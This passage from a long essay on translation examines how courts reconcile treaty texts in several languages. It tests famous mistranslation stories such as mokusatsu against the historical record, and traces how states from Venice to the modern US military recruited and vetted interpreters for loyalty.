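Whether the United States had broken an obligation depended on article 41 of the court's Statute, which has equally authentic English and French texts.

| Subject | French text | English text |
|---|---|---|
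| What the court may do | *indiquer* | "indicate" |
| What should happen to the measures | *doivent être prises* ("must be taken") | "ought to be taken" |
| What the court sends to the parties | notice of *l'indication* | notice of "the measures suggested" |

The United States relied on the words "indicate", "ought" and "suggested". The International Court of Justice (2001) accepted that the texts were "not in total harmony". The Statute had no rule for resolving the difference, so the court turned to article 33(4) of the Vienna Convention. It regarded that article as customary law, which therefore applied even though the Statute was older than the Convention. The court reasoned that the Statute's object and purpose was to let it settle disputes by binding decisions. It concluded that provisional measures had to be binding, because it could not settle a dispute this way if a party was free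 to destroy the rights at stake before judgment.

The judges thought this was enough, but they also looked at the drafting history. In 1920 a Brazilian jurist, Raul Fernandes, had proposed letting the court "order" measures. The drafters preferred a weaker verb because the court could not enforce an order. The judges answered that an order can be binding even if nobody can enforce it. The records also weaken the American argument about "suggested". A subcommittee had changed "suggest" to "indicate" in the first paragraph of the English text, to match the French, but left "measures suggested" in the second.

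Hansen-Lohrey finds it unclear whether the court stretched "ought" to mean "must" or preferred the French text. The court was also deciding how much power it had, which gave it an interest in the French wording. Still, its argument from purpose is strong in this case, because no later judgment could restore Walter LaGrand's rights.

### The narrower meaning

An older approach was to look for the meaning that the texts shared. Burgis recounts that Euripides Mavrommatis, a Greek investor, obtained concessions from the Ottoman government just before the First World War to supply Jerusalem with water and electricity. Britain then took over Palestine under a League of Nations mandate, and its administration gave a rival, Pinhas Rutenberg, an electricity concession that could require the expropriation of conflicting ones. Greece sued on Mavrommatis's behalf.

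*The Mavrommatis Palestine Concessions* (1924), a judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, dealt partly with whether the administration had used its power under the mandate to provide for "public control" of public works, or *contrôle public* in the French text. The French word can cover mere inspection or supervision, while the English suggests power to direct. The judges held that when one of two equally authoritative texts seems wider, they must adopt the more limited meaning that fits both. They added that this was especially appropriate because the mandate imposed obligations on Britain and had probably first been drafted in English.

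Even under this limited meaning, the court agreed to hear the Jerusalem claim. But it refused to hear a further complaint from Greece because it found that officials had exercised only a power of "advice and supervision", which was not public control. A commentary on that ruling, *Mavrommatis case on readaptation of the Jerusalem concessions*, calls the reasoning "somewhat strained". The court might have reached the opposite result if it had adopted the wider French meaning.

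The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the Vienna Convention, declined to make the 1924 approach a general rule. According to Hansen-Lohrey, the Commission rejected picking the "lowest common denominator" and wanted courts to apply normal methods of interpretation first.

Article 33 can still lead to the narrower meaning, as it did in a dispute over the Young Loan, which Germany had raised in 1930 to help pay reparations after the First World War. Under a 1953 agreement on its debts, Germany had to adjust payments to bondholders using the "least depreciated currency" if exchange rates moved far enough. Germany raised the official value of the mark in 1961 and 1969. Belgium, France, Switzerland, Britain and the United States argued that other currencies had thereby depreciated against the mark and that the bondholders should receive more. Germany replied that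 *Abwertung*, the word in the German text, meant a formal devaluation by a government.

In *The Kingdom of Belgium, the French Republic, The Swiss Confederation* (1980), a majority of the Arbitral Tribunal for the Agreement on German External Debts sided with Germany. It reasoned that the English and French words were wider but vague, and that the German meaning was one they could have. It also found that this meaning best suited the purpose of the agreement, and it refused to give the English text extra weight because it was the original.

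Refusing to give the original draft automatic priority has a drawback, because that draft can be good evidence of what the negotiators intended. But legislators may approve a different version from the one negotiators worked on. Mexico's Senate, for example, considered the Spanish text of an investment treaty with Slovakia that the two governments may have negotiated in English. If the English text had automatically prevailed, Mexico would have been bound by a version its Senate had not approved.

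Hansen-Lohrey discusses two cases that help show when a court will choose the wider meaning. One concerned American investors' property rights in Italy, and the other concerned whether Canada had provided "goods" when it let companies harvest standing timber.

| Case | Words in dispute | Meaning chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mavrommatis, 1924 | "public control", *contrôle public* | The narrower |
| Young Loan, 1980 | "depreciated", *dépréciée*, *Abwertung* | The narrower, from the German |
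| Elettronica Sicula, 1989 | "interests", *diritti reali* (property rights) | The narrower, from the Italian |
| LaGrand, 2001 | "ought", *doivent* | The stricter, from the French |
| Softwood Lumber, 2004 | "goods", *biens*, *bienes* | The wider, from the French and Spanish |

In the timber case, "goods" had both a wide and a narrow sense in English, but only the wide one matched the French and Spanish. The appeal judges at the World Trade Organization chose the wide sense because it was compatible with every text. The judges in the Italian case chose the narrow sense of "interests" for the same reason. LaGrand was harder because "ought" does not normally mean "must".

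### Butter coupons in the European Union

The European Union has 24 official languages, and its laws are generally equally authentic in all of them. A court in one country cannot safely rely on the version in its own language alone, because a court elsewhere may be applying a version with a different meaning to the same problem.

*Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969) arose when the European Communities had only four official languages. The European Commission had allowed member states to sell surplus butter cheaply to people on welfare. The German and Dutch versions of its decision required buyers to present a coupon bearing their name, while the French and Italian versions required only an "individualised" coupon. Erich Stauder, who lived in Ulm, objected to revealing his name to shopkeepers.

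The European Court of Justice held that no version could be interpreted in isolation. It looked for the Commission's real intention and aim in all four languages, and chose the least burdensome reading that would achieve that aim. A number could identify a coupon as well as a name, so Stauder did not have to give his. The Commission could hardly have meant to treat poor Germans more strictly than poor Italians. The drafting history supported the court's reading, since a committee had proposed dropping the requirement for a name and the Commission had intended to accept the proposal.

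The judges did not decide by counting versions, which would have produced a tie. Their task was easier than interpreting a treaty between rivals, because the Commission was the only author and had one policy on butter.

### Where the procedure fails

Article 33 rests on the idea that a treaty has one set of terms and one common intention, even when its texts seem to differ. This is sensible when two states agreed on something but expressed it badly. If they never agreed, as may have happened at Waitangi, applying the article still produces a single meaning, which may bind one party to a promise it did not knowingly make. The Vienna Convention separately allows a state to challenge its consent because of error or fraud, but the state has to prove it.

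Sometimes a treaty's language versions share no common meaning. A 1969 African refugee convention allows people to qualify as refugees if they flee events "seriously disturbing public order". Hansen-Lohrey argues that the English covers public peace and security, the French *ordre public* adds the protection of individual rights, and the Arabic *al-nizam al-'amm* also includes public morality. Under the narrow English meaning, someone fleeing a brutal government that maintained public peace might get no protection. Because the convention's purpose is protective, she would read the phrase to include individual rights. This is a reasonable reading, but another lawyer could accept the same purpose and define public order differently.

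The procedure also depends on courts being able to identify and read the authentic texts. Turkish companies brought claims against Turkmenistan under a 1992 investment treaty, which Love and Gupta describe as negotiated in English and authenticated in English and Russian. *The Kilic and Sehil Decisions* recounts a claim that someone had altered a Turkish version to remove the reference to English or Russian as authentic. Nobody found a Turkmen version. The arbitrators also relied on translators and had to choose between materially different translations of the Russian. Two tribunals reached opposite conclusions about whether a company had to sue in Turkmenistan's courts before going to arbitration.

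Even a good interpretation usually comes too late to prevent the harm. Germany won its case over the LaGrands on 27 June 2001, more than two years after Walter's execution.

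## Whether famous mistranslations changed history

In the LaGrand case, the judges could explain exactly what depended on the difference between "ought" and *doivent*. Popular stories about mistranslation usually make bigger claims on weaker evidence, such as that one wrong word destroyed a city. Three questions help to test them:

1. Was the rendering wrong?
2. Did the person who made the decision rely on it?
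3. Would that person have decided differently with a better one?

A mistranslation changed the decision only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Even in the wool sale, where the innkeeper told the farmer eight coins when the merchant had offered nine, the answer to the third is no. The farmer sold at eight and would also have sold at nine, so the lie cost him forty coins without changing his decision.

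### What *mokusatsu* meant

On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, calling for Japan's unconditional surrender and threatening "prompt and utter destruction" if it refused. Two days later a reporter asked the Japanese prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, for his view. Suzuki reportedly answered that the government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

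*Mokusatsu* is written with the characters for "silence" and "kill". According to *Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations* (Naimushin, 2021), the 1918 and 1931 editions of the Kenkyusha Japanese-English dictionary gave two meanings, "take no notice of, ignore" and "treat with silent contempt". In 1950 Kazuo Kawai, a lecturer at Stanford University, argued that Suzuki had only meant to withhold comment, and that the translation "ignore" had led to the bombing. Later, the essay *Mokusatsu* in a US National Security Agency journal accused the unknown translator of "a horrible disservice" for not mentioning the milder meaning.

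The essay opens with a dictionary entry that includes "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity". Naimushin found that this meaning first appeared in the 1954 edition, and he thinks the editors added it to support Kawai's story. The date alone does not prove that this was their reason, but it means a translator who consulted the dictionary in 1945 would not have found this meaning.

Several English versions of the government's position were in circulation:

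| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Report by Domei, the Japanese news agency, the day before Suzuki spoke | Japan would ignore the declaration and fight "till the bitter end" |
| American monitors' translation of Domei's report of Suzuki's answer | "ignore it entirely" |
| Domei's own English translation of the answer | "ignore" |
| Version that Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, apparently saw | "unworthy of public notice" |
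| International news agencies, according to the NSA essay | "not worthy of comment" |

The last two sound more contemptuous than "ignore", but the older dictionary meanings allow for contempt. The rest of Suzuki's answer also makes a milder reading hard to support. In the American translation, reprinted in the State Department's *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki*, he calls the declaration a "rehash" of an earlier one and says the government "does not find any important value in it". He adds that Japan will "resolutely fight for the successful conclusion of this war". Even if *mokusatsu* were translated as "withhold comment", Suzuki would still be promising to fight on.

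### Whether Suzuki said it

The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa (2023), in *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, says it is unclear whether Suzuki used the word *mokusatsu* or reporters chose it to interpret an ambiguous answer. Japanese newspapers had announced that morning that the government intended to *mokusatsu* the declaration, so the word was already in use before his press conference.

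A Domei translator who was there remembered Suzuki saying "no comment". The translator later said he should have translated *mokusatsu* that way, but that nobody in Japan knew the expression at the time. Naimushin takes "the expression" to mean *mokusatsu*, which is hard to believe because the word had been in the dictionary since 1918. He more likely meant the English phrase "no comment".

If his memory was right, somebody changed Suzuki's message in Japanese, before it was translated into English. An American working from Domei's transmission could not have corrected it. The translator's account is also a late recollection by someone whose work others had blamed for Hiroshima.

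Suzuki's private remarks suggest that "ignore" was accurate. Richard Frank, in *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, quotes him telling the Cabinet Advisory Council that the offer showed the Allies needed to end the war, and that "if we hold firm, they will yield before we do". The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, who favored peace, also said the government would ignore the declaration and that there was "no need to rush". The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, saw room for negotiation, so "ignore" leaves out part of the government's thinking, though Suzuki left it out too.

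### What Washington relied on

The NSA essay claims that American officials were angered by Suzuki's tone and then decided to drop the bomb. But Thomas Handy, the acting army chief of staff, signed the written order three days before Suzuki answered and a day before the Allies issued the declaration. The Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* describes the order, in which Handy told General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces, to deliver the first "special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August.

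The Japanese reply was still relevant. Frank points out that the order left more than a week in which President Truman could have cancelled the attack if Japan had accepted. But Truman did not need to make a new decision after hearing from Suzuki. In *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), a collection of documents with commentary, the historian Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans to use the bomb".

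Truman had a second source of information, because American codebreakers were reading messages between Togo and his ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, under a programme called Magic. Japan hoped that the Soviet Union, still neutral, would mediate. Togo told Sato that Japan was not seeking "anything like an unconditional surrender". Sato replied that the best terms available were unconditional surrender with the imperial house preserved, and on 21 July Togo rejected even that. American officials could read about the exchange in the next day's intelligence summary.

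Decoded military messages showed the Japanese army preparing for a great battle against an invasion. On 27 July, the day before Suzuki's press conference, naval analysts concluded from the diplomatic and military messages that Japan was very unlikely to surrender on acceptable terms while its army thought it could defeat the first landing. Frank found that the same officials received summaries of both, and that couriers took them to Truman at Potsdam with a delay of about three days.

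It is harder to prove how much these summaries influenced Truman. Officials were forbidden to keep copies or record what they did in response, so Frank has to infer the summaries' effect from the timing. Wiley, in *The Uncertain Summer of 1945*, also cautions that intercepts were "by no means the sole basis" for strategic decisions. Officials also interpreted the intercepts differently. Frank reports that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took Togo's message of 21 July as a sign that Japan would fight on, while in Hasegawa's account Stimson thought Japan might be close to surrender. Even so, Byrnes formed his view a week before Suzuki spoke to reporters.

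### Whether "no comment" would have saved Hiroshima

The Allies had said in the declaration that they would "brook no delay". Frank argues that failing to reply was therefore a rejection. To avoid rejecting the terms, Suzuki would have had to accept them, or at least ask for time and stop promising to fight, and a translator could not have done either for him.

The Japanese government had not agreed on a position that a better translation could have conveyed. Its six-member Supreme War Council had to be unanimous. According to Hasegawa, the council did not meet after Hiroshima until 9 August, once Soviet troops had attacked Manchuria, and it remained divided even when news of the atomic bombing of Nagasaki arrived during the meeting. The emperor then had to settle the matter. Even his first acceptance, in the early hours of 10 August, came with a condition about his powers that the United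 States refused.

Hasegawa and Frank disagree about why the declaration Truman issued left out an earlier draft's promise that Japan could keep a constitutional monarchy. Hasegawa thinks Truman and Byrnes removed the promise partly because they expected Japan to reject the declaration without it, which would justify using the bomb before the Soviet Union entered the war. Suzuki's reported answer then gave them "a convenient justification", and they ignored a message in which Togo said Japan was prepared to negotiate on the basis of the declaration. Frank finds no document in which either man stated such a plan. He notes that the military chiefs had recommended removing the promise for other reasons, including a fear that Japanese might read it as a threat to depose the reigning emperor.

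Frank has the better evidence on the removal of the promise, but the translation matters little in either account. If Hasegawa is right, a milder version of Suzuki's answer would have made a weaker excuse for an attack already under way. If Frank is right, American leaders already had good reason to expect a refusal. *Mokusatsu* therefore fails the first test, judging by Suzuki's whole answer, and fails the third even if the translation was poor.

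### Khrushchev, Carter and Sato

In November 1956, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western diplomats in Moscow, "My vas pokhoronim". His interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, translated this literally as "We will bury you", and Western newspapers treated it as a threat. Khrushchev had just said that history was on the Soviet side, and Marxists expected capitalism's own workers to destroy it. "We will be at your funeral" would have been closer to what he meant, but still unfriendly.

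Khrushchev later explained that he had not meant burying anyone with a shovel. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the explanation fits the sentence he spoke just before the remark. The literal translation was therefore accurate but misleading without the context. However, it is difficult to name any decision that depended on it. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in Hungary earlier that month, and Western governments were already suspicious of Moscow before he made the remark at a reception.

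President Carter's interpreter in Warsaw in 1977 undoubtedly made mistakes, including the "abandoned" and "lusts" that Roland describes. This is the clearest case of mistranslation among these stories, but it did not change history. The speech was a ceremonial one on arrival, and Polish officials are unlikely to have believed that Carter had abandoned the United States, or to have based any policy on it. The mistakes embarrassed Carter, and he used a different interpreter for the state banquet.

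The story about Prime Minister Eisaku Sato (no relation to the wartime ambassador) is more plausible because Nixon wanted something definite from him. Nixon had promised American textile makers protection from imports, and he pressed Sato on this at their meeting in Washington in November 1969. Sato supposedly answered *zensho shimasu*, roughly "I will deal with it appropriately", which Japanese politicians often say when they intend to do little. Nixon supposedly heard a promise and felt betrayed when Japan did not limit its exports. Roland's doubtful anecdote about Emperor Hirohito and Nixon may be a garbled version of this one.

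It is disputed whether Sato used the phrase. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and Sato's secret emissary, Kei Wakaizumi, both wrote in their memoirs that they had privately discussed textiles and the return of Okinawa to Japan before the meeting. If their accounts are right, Nixon was relying on more than one polite phrase, and Sato may have made a real promise that he could not keep because Japanese manufacturers and the trade ministry resisted. A clearer translation might have made Nixon less angry, but it would not have persuaded the manufacturers to sell less.

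### Bismarck's edited telegram

Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, made the important changes to the Ems telegram of July 1870, working in his own language. The French ambassador had approached King Wilhelm I of Prussia at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise that no member of his family would ever again seek the Spanish throne. The king refused. Later that day he learned that his relative had withdrawn, and he sent an aide to tell the ambassador so and to say that he had nothing more to add. One of the king's officials telegraphed an account to Bismarck, with permission to publish it.

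Bismarck cut the Ems telegram so that the king seemed to have answered the French demand by refusing to see the ambassador again. He added no false statement, but the omissions made an awkward exchange read like a deliberate snub. France declared war within a week.

A French news agency also mistranslated the German text. The German called the king's aide an *Adjutant*, an officer of high standing, but the agency wrote *adjudant*, a non-commissioned officer, so the king seemed to have sent a sergeant to dismiss an ambassador. Many French readers probably relied on this version, but Bismarck had already put the snub into the German text. The French government also had its own ambassador's reports from Ems and went to war anyway. As with Crispi's use of the Italian text of Wuchale, the politician who chose which version to publish mattered more than the translator.

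### Why the stories spread

The *mokusatsu* story can be told in one sentence, but rebutting it requires explaining an order from Handy, two sets of intercepts and the rules of the Japanese war council. In 1953 *Harper's Magazine* ran an article called "The Great Mokusatsu Mistake", with the subtitle "Was This the Deadliest Error of Our Time?" Few of its American readers would have known enough Japanese to judge.

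People who knew languages also repeated the story. Naimushin admits that he taught it early in his career, along with "We will bury you". The NSA essay was written for professional linguists, yet it names Stalin among the leaders who issued the declaration, which he did not sign. It also describes a Pentagon colonel shouting at a private who has tried to explain that *mokusatsu* has two meanings, then notes that the scene may never have happened. Translators have a reason to like such stories, which make their work look important.

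The stories also suit the principals, because they shift the blame to the interpreter. Naimushin thinks the *mokusatsu* myth exonerates the Japanese government for rejecting the declaration. It can also comfort Americans, since an attack caused by a misunderstanding is easier to regret than one officials had planned for months. Likewise, a politician who broke a promise on textiles looks better if the promise was only a mistranslation.

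### Where a wrong word can decide the outcome

A mistranslation is most likely to change a decision when one person has to act quickly, cannot check the translation against another source, and would decide differently if a single fact changed. Heads of government rarely decide on war that way, because they have ambassadors, intelligence reports and plans made months earlier. A hospital doctor with an unconscious patient may have only what the family says. The case of Willie Ramirez in Florida, where staff misunderstood one Spanish word, therefore fits these conditions better than Hiroshima does.

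## Choosing interpreters for loyalty: trained nationals and vetted locals

Employers who could not check a translation often tried to choose a translator they could trust. They could put pressure on someone sent from home through that person's family and career, but the newcomer might take years to learn the language. A local was already fluent and knew which official to visit and what gift to bring, but the other side could pressure a local too. From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, several European governments tried to train their own interpreters for Istanbul. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the American and British armies needed thousands of interpreters quickly, so they hired many locals and tried to screen out the disloyal ones.

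### Venetian boys in Istanbul

Rothman explains that Venice divided people into citizens, colonial subjects and non-subjects, and assumed that each group had a fixed degree of loyalty. Dragomans from Pera were the sultan's subjects, so Venice considered them the least loyal. In 1583 the bailo Paolo Contarini argued that Venice's own people would speak boldly to the Ottomans, while the sultan's subjects were afraid to.

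Venice began its training scheme in 1551 with two pupils, both grown men, who took a five-year course at the bailo's house (Marizzi 2022, *Die Erkundung des Morgenlandes zu Beginn der Neuzeit*). The Venetians called trainees *giovani di lingua*, or language youths. The law at first set a minimum age of twenty, but the baili were soon taking boys of ten or even younger. Most stayed for seven years or more. Ruggiero Tarsia had been an apprentice for twenty-four years when he applied for promotion in 1652, and had worked in Crete, Corfu and with the navy.

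The apprentices' lessons were often poor. A Muslim schoolmaster came to the house for a few hours a day. In 1641 a bailo praised the current schoolmaster's refined Turkish, Persian and Arabic, but the man knew no Italian or Greek, so beginners could not understand him. He had no classroom, drank heavily and taught whoever turned up. The bailo was reassured, however, that he had never mentioned religion to his pupils. Two other baili reported that apprentices wasted their first two or three years. Apprentices learned much of the job by following senior dragomans on their rounds.

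Another bailo, Sebastian Venier, thought there was no good age to send a Venetian. Parents either kept young boys at home or let them go and saw them fall prey to "a thousand strange accidents". Older ones could not learn languages and were too used to doing as they liked. Some of those who went ran up debts, took local lovers or converted to Islam.

Ninety-four apprentices and dragomans are known to have served Venice in Istanbul between 1570 and 1720. Only fifteen came from Venetian citizen families, and only seven of those became dragomans. At least fifty-five were Ottoman subjects. The training scheme was meant to make Venice less dependent on the families of Pera, but most of its apprentices were sons of those families. It was still useful to Venice, because the boys learned Italian and Venetian manners in the bailo's house, and other embassies tried to poach them. Venice still had the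 same reason to distrust them, though, because they remained the sultan's subjects.

### French schools in Istanbul and Paris

Louis XIV's minister Colbert set up a French school for interpreters in 1669. Hitzel, in *Les Jeunes de langue de Péra-lès-Constantinople*, notes that the Marseille Chamber of Commerce had asked for it. French merchants in the Levant blamed local interpreters for heavy losses. *Histoire du Collège de Louis-le-Grand*, Émond's history of the Paris college that later housed the pupils, calls those interpreters mercenary and uneducated men, degraded by despotism. Émond gives no example of a bad translation, so his description is better evidence of French prejudice than of how the interpreters worked.

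To find loyal interpreters, Marseille merchants had already been sending godsons and nephews to learn the language and customs, according to 15 Minute History's *French Child Ambassadors in the East*. A nephew was close enough to the family to look after its interests, while a son had to stay home and learn the business.

Under Colbert's scheme, the king was to send six French-born boys a year for three years to Capuchin friars in Istanbul and Smyrna (now Izmir). A year later the government reduced this to six boys every three years. In 1718 it fixed the number at twelve and the fee at 470 livres per boy. Marizzi reports that the first pupils were nine or ten years old and the friars taught them too little and concentrated on religion.

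In 1700 Louis XIV also tried the opposite approach, with twelve scholarships that brought Christian boys from the Ottoman Empire to the Jesuit college in Paris. Émond says they were Armenians who were supposed to go home and help Catholic missionaries. The French ambassador was disappointed with the graduates of both schools, reporting that they served themselves rather than the king or the Church, as merchants or as dragomans for other countries. Being born in France evidently did little to keep graduates loyal when other embassies in Istanbul wanted their skills.

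The government combined the two schools in 1721. It chose ten French boys aged about eight, alternating between families in France and French families in the Levant. They studied Latin at the Paris college, where two visiting masters taught them Turkish and Arabic. If a boy proved unsuitable, the principal could have him replaced before anyone paid for his voyage. The others finished their training in Istanbul. Berridge says they arrived there at fifteen or sixteen, but Hitzel says twenty. The royal treasury paid for the training in Paris, and the merchants of Marseille for the training in Istanbul.

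Hitzel regards 1721 to 1762 as the school's best years. But places went to the sons of merchants and dragomans, and BnF's *L'École des Jeunes de Langue* describes how this produced dynasties much like those of Pera. The Chaberts, for example, were French by origin but became the sultan's subjects by marrying into local families. Brothers from one generation of the family interpreted for France, Naples, Poland, England and Austria. The standard of teaching fell after France expelled the Jesuits in 1762.

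### Why Vienna brought its pupils home

The Habsburgs opened a school in Istanbul in 1645. Marizzi finds that some of its first pupils converted to Islam, some barely studied, and others lost their places for betraying state secrets. The embassy then turned to boys from dragoman families and boys with good recommendations. Some pupils played pranks at Ottoman state receptions, where they were supposed to be learning diplomatic manners. Habsburg envoys were also accused of making money from admissions.

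Spain had even less success when it sent two youths to Istanbul after making peace with the Ottomans in the late eighteenth century. One died of plague at twenty-five, and the other went home ill in 1792. The Spanish ambassador asked for a proper school, but the government in Madrid refused.

In 1754 Empress Maria Theresa founded the Oriental Academy in Vienna. Officials expected to control student interpreters better there and to spend less on them. They had also come to doubt that an ambassador was the right person to bring up teenagers. The first director was a Jesuit, Josef Franz. Austria-Forum's *Orientalische Akademie* lists Turkish, other languages, law, fencing and dancing among the subjects. From 1812 the full course took five years.

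One pupil, Joseph von Hammer-Purgstall, entered in 1789 at fifteen and was interpreting for a visiting Turkish delegation the next year. He later became one of the most influential European scholars of Ottoman history and literature. Another former pupil, Franz Thugut, rose to be Habsburg envoy in Istanbul. Thugut objected to one young translator who was talented but, he wrote, "turns pale at the mere mention of plague".

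According to Szabó's *Die juristische Bildung an der k.u.k. Konsularakademie*, by the middle of the nineteenth century the Academy had come under secular control and taught mainly political and legal subjects. The Vienna School of International Studies traces its origins to the Academy. The Academy had been founded to train dragomans, but its more lasting achievement was to train diplomats who knew the languages themselves. An envoy like Thugut still needed dragomans for daily business, but they could not assume that he didn't understand the language.

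### The British compromise

English attempts to do without local dragomans failed in the seventeenth century. An experiment with men from Britain came to nothing in the 1640s, and a later scheme to educate Greek boys at Oxford also disappointed. In the 1660s Paul Rycaut, the embassy's secretary, still hoped for a "Seminary of young Englishmen" who would speak "without the usual mincing and submission".

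Berridge credits the next attempt to the Levant Company, not the Foreign Office. In 1810 the company raised the pay of trainees to attract "young men of respectable connections". The following year it appointed George Wood, a British-born man who had interpreted for Lord Elgin in Egypt. In June 1814, unhappy with the local dragomans' results, it asked the ambassador, Robert Liston, for a plan to recruit young Englishmen.

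Liston replied towards the end of the year that boys would have to come at ten or twelve, or fifteen at the latest, to speak perfect Turkish. The work was drudgery and a commitment for life, so well-off families would find something better for their sons at home. He therefore suggested looking in charitable institutions, by which he apparently meant orphanages and poorhouses. Two or three boys could board with a respectable family near the embassy. They would also need to spend a year or two back in Britain to "refresh their patriotism" and keep up their English.

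He wanted these boys to work alongside the local dragomans, whose tact he valued, and thought that even one fully qualified Englishman would be worth having. The company had hoped for recruits from better families and at lower cost. In April 1816 it was still waiting for Liston to take the plan further, and meanwhile agreed to employ the first dragoman's grandson.

The embassy instead got an oriental secretary, a British-born official who knew Turkish and ranked above the dragomans. In 1817 Liston told the foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, that such a man would make the ambassador "in some degree independent of the common class of interpreters". The first to hold the title was Terrick Hamilton, a vicar's son whom the government had sent out at thirty-one to train as principal interpreter, though he was reportedly not very good at it.

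Liston already had a successor in mind. In 1812 he had brought out a family friend's son, Robert Liston Elliot, who was young enough to pick up the Turkish accent "in perfection" before going on to Cambridge. Elliot became oriental secretary in 1820. He was to study Ottoman procedure, spend time with the dragomans and interpret confidential business when necessary. The local dragomans continued the daily visits to the Porte.

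This division of labour was sensible because it kept the locals' contacts and gave the ambassador someone who could judge their Turkish, but it did not protect his secrets. When Stratford Canning returned as ambassador in 1826, he learned that the first dragoman, Francis Chabert, was under strong suspicion of passing embassy business to the Prussian envoy. Elliot had been oriental secretary for about six years by then, and his Turkish might have helped him notice when a protest had been weakened in translation. It could not help him find out what Chabert said to the envoy in private.

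The Chabert affair strengthened the case for British-born dragomans. A trial with English students in the 1840s failed, and Britain did not open a successful school in Istanbul until 1877. Even then, nationality was an uncertain guide to loyalty. Gerald Fitzmaurice, one of the embassy's last two chief dragomans, was an Irish Catholic, and a former honorary attaché wrote in 1913 that he "loathes ... England". This was one colleague's opinion of his politics and does not show that Fitzmaurice ever served his employers badly.

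### The Ottoman Translation Office

When the Greek revolt began in 1821, the Ottoman government stopped trusting the Phanariot families that supplied its Grand Dragomans and executed Constantine Mourouzis, who held the post. The same year it created the Translation Office to train Turkish translators.

Few Muslims in Istanbul knew a European language well, so the office began with a convert to Islam, Yahya Efendi, as translator and teacher. It remained a minor department until the 1830s, when an Egyptian army defeated the Ottomans at Konya and the sultan had to accept Russian protection. European diplomacy became more urgent, and the government raised the translators' salaries. The office went on to supply most of the staff for Ottoman embassies in Europe. Lewis called the office "one of the avenues to preferment and power", and two of its young translators, Âli and Fuad, became grand viziers.

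The office had an advantage over the European schools in Istanbul because its recruits learned at home and could hope for a career in their own government, whereas a Venetian boy who did well had to make his life in a foreign city. An Ottoman clerk could therefore pursue his ambitions by serving his own state loyally. But it took years to produce enough good translators, and an army that has just invaded a country needs them sooner.

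### Screening interpreters in Iraq and Afghanistan

The US military sorted its interpreters and translators, whom it called linguists, into three categories. The government grants a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information, after investigating a person's background.

| Category | Usual recruits | Security check | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Locals | Screening but no clearance | Patrols, checkpoints and meetings with villagers |
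| II | US citizens | Secret clearance | Work with commanders and on some classified material |
| III | US citizens | Top secret clearance | Sensitive intelligence work |

Clearance investigators in the United States could check tax records and talk to former employers. Much of Afghanistan had no such records, so screeners there interviewed candidates, compared their fingerprints and iris scans with databases of suspects, and gave them polygraph tests. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions, and the examiner looks for signs of stress that might indicate a lie.

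Such tests are a poor way to find a few enemies among many honest applicants. In a hypothetical pool of a thousand applicants, ten secretly work for insurgents. The test catches eight of them, but it also fails one honest person in ten. The army turns away 107 people, of whom 99 are honest, and hires two insurgents. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. An honest interpreter who failed could lose his job and, later, his chance of a visa.

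Enemies could exploit the screening too. Janis Shinwari, an Afghan interpreter, saved the life of an American officer, Matt Zeller, in a firefight in 2008. The US government gave Shinwari a visa in 2013 but soon revoked it. Zeller believed the Taliban had phoned in a false tip. Shinwari got the visa back after further questioning and a campaign by Zeller, but few interpreters had an American officer to argue for them in public.

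### Betrayal by people with clearances

Some of the best-documented betrayals involved citizens whom their governments had already approved. Mariam Thompson, a Lebanese-born American with a top secret clearance, worked as a contract linguist at a special operations base in Erbil, Iraq. Over video calls, she had become romantically attached to a Lebanese man linked to the militant group Hezbollah. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, he asked her for information about the people who had helped the Americans.

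Computer logs showed Thompson opening dozens of files on human sources that she had no need to see. Investigators also found a handwritten note in Arabic under her mattress. She had passed on the identities of at least eight sources, and in 2021 a court sentenced her to twenty-three years in prison. The charges concerned the names she gave away, not how she translated.

Another contract linguist obtained American citizenship and a security clearance under a false name, then took classified documents from an army unit in Iraq. Corporal Daniel James, an Iranian-born British soldier who interpreted for the NATO commander in Kabul, emailed an Iranian military attaché in 2006 to offer his services. A London court convicted him in 2008.

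These cases show that a clearance describes a person's past. Thompson's relationship began years after she became an American, and the record of her computer activity exposed her. The cases do not show that citizens were less loyal than locals. A village interpreter had fewer secrets to sell because he had no access to the files Thompson opened, and an army might simply dismiss a local suspect, without a trial that left a public record.

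### Loyal interpreters who translated badly

Investigators who look for hidden loyalties do not learn how good an interpreter's vocabulary and memory are, or whether he leaves things out. A man who hates the Taliban may still not know the Pashto for "ceasefire", so an army has to test language separately.

Those tests were open to abuse, so an interpreter could be vetted and hired without being able to do the job. In 2010 a former employee who was suing Mission Essential Personnel, a large supplier of interpreters for Afghanistan, alleged that more than a quarter of its interpreters had failed language tests and gone to work anyway. The company denied the claim. US prosecutors later charged recruiters for another contract with having other people take telephone language tests for candidates who could not pass.

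A film that the photographer John D. McHugh made for the *Guardian* in 2008 shows how this could look on patrol. American soldiers ask an Afghan elder about the Taliban, and he explains at length why the villagers are afraid to help. The interpreter gives the soldiers only the gist. Nothing in the scene suggests that he sympathised with the Taliban. He may have been tired, or thought the Americans wanted a short answer. But the soldiers missed the elder's reasons, from which they could have learned what the village needed before it could cooperate.

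### Threats and promised visas

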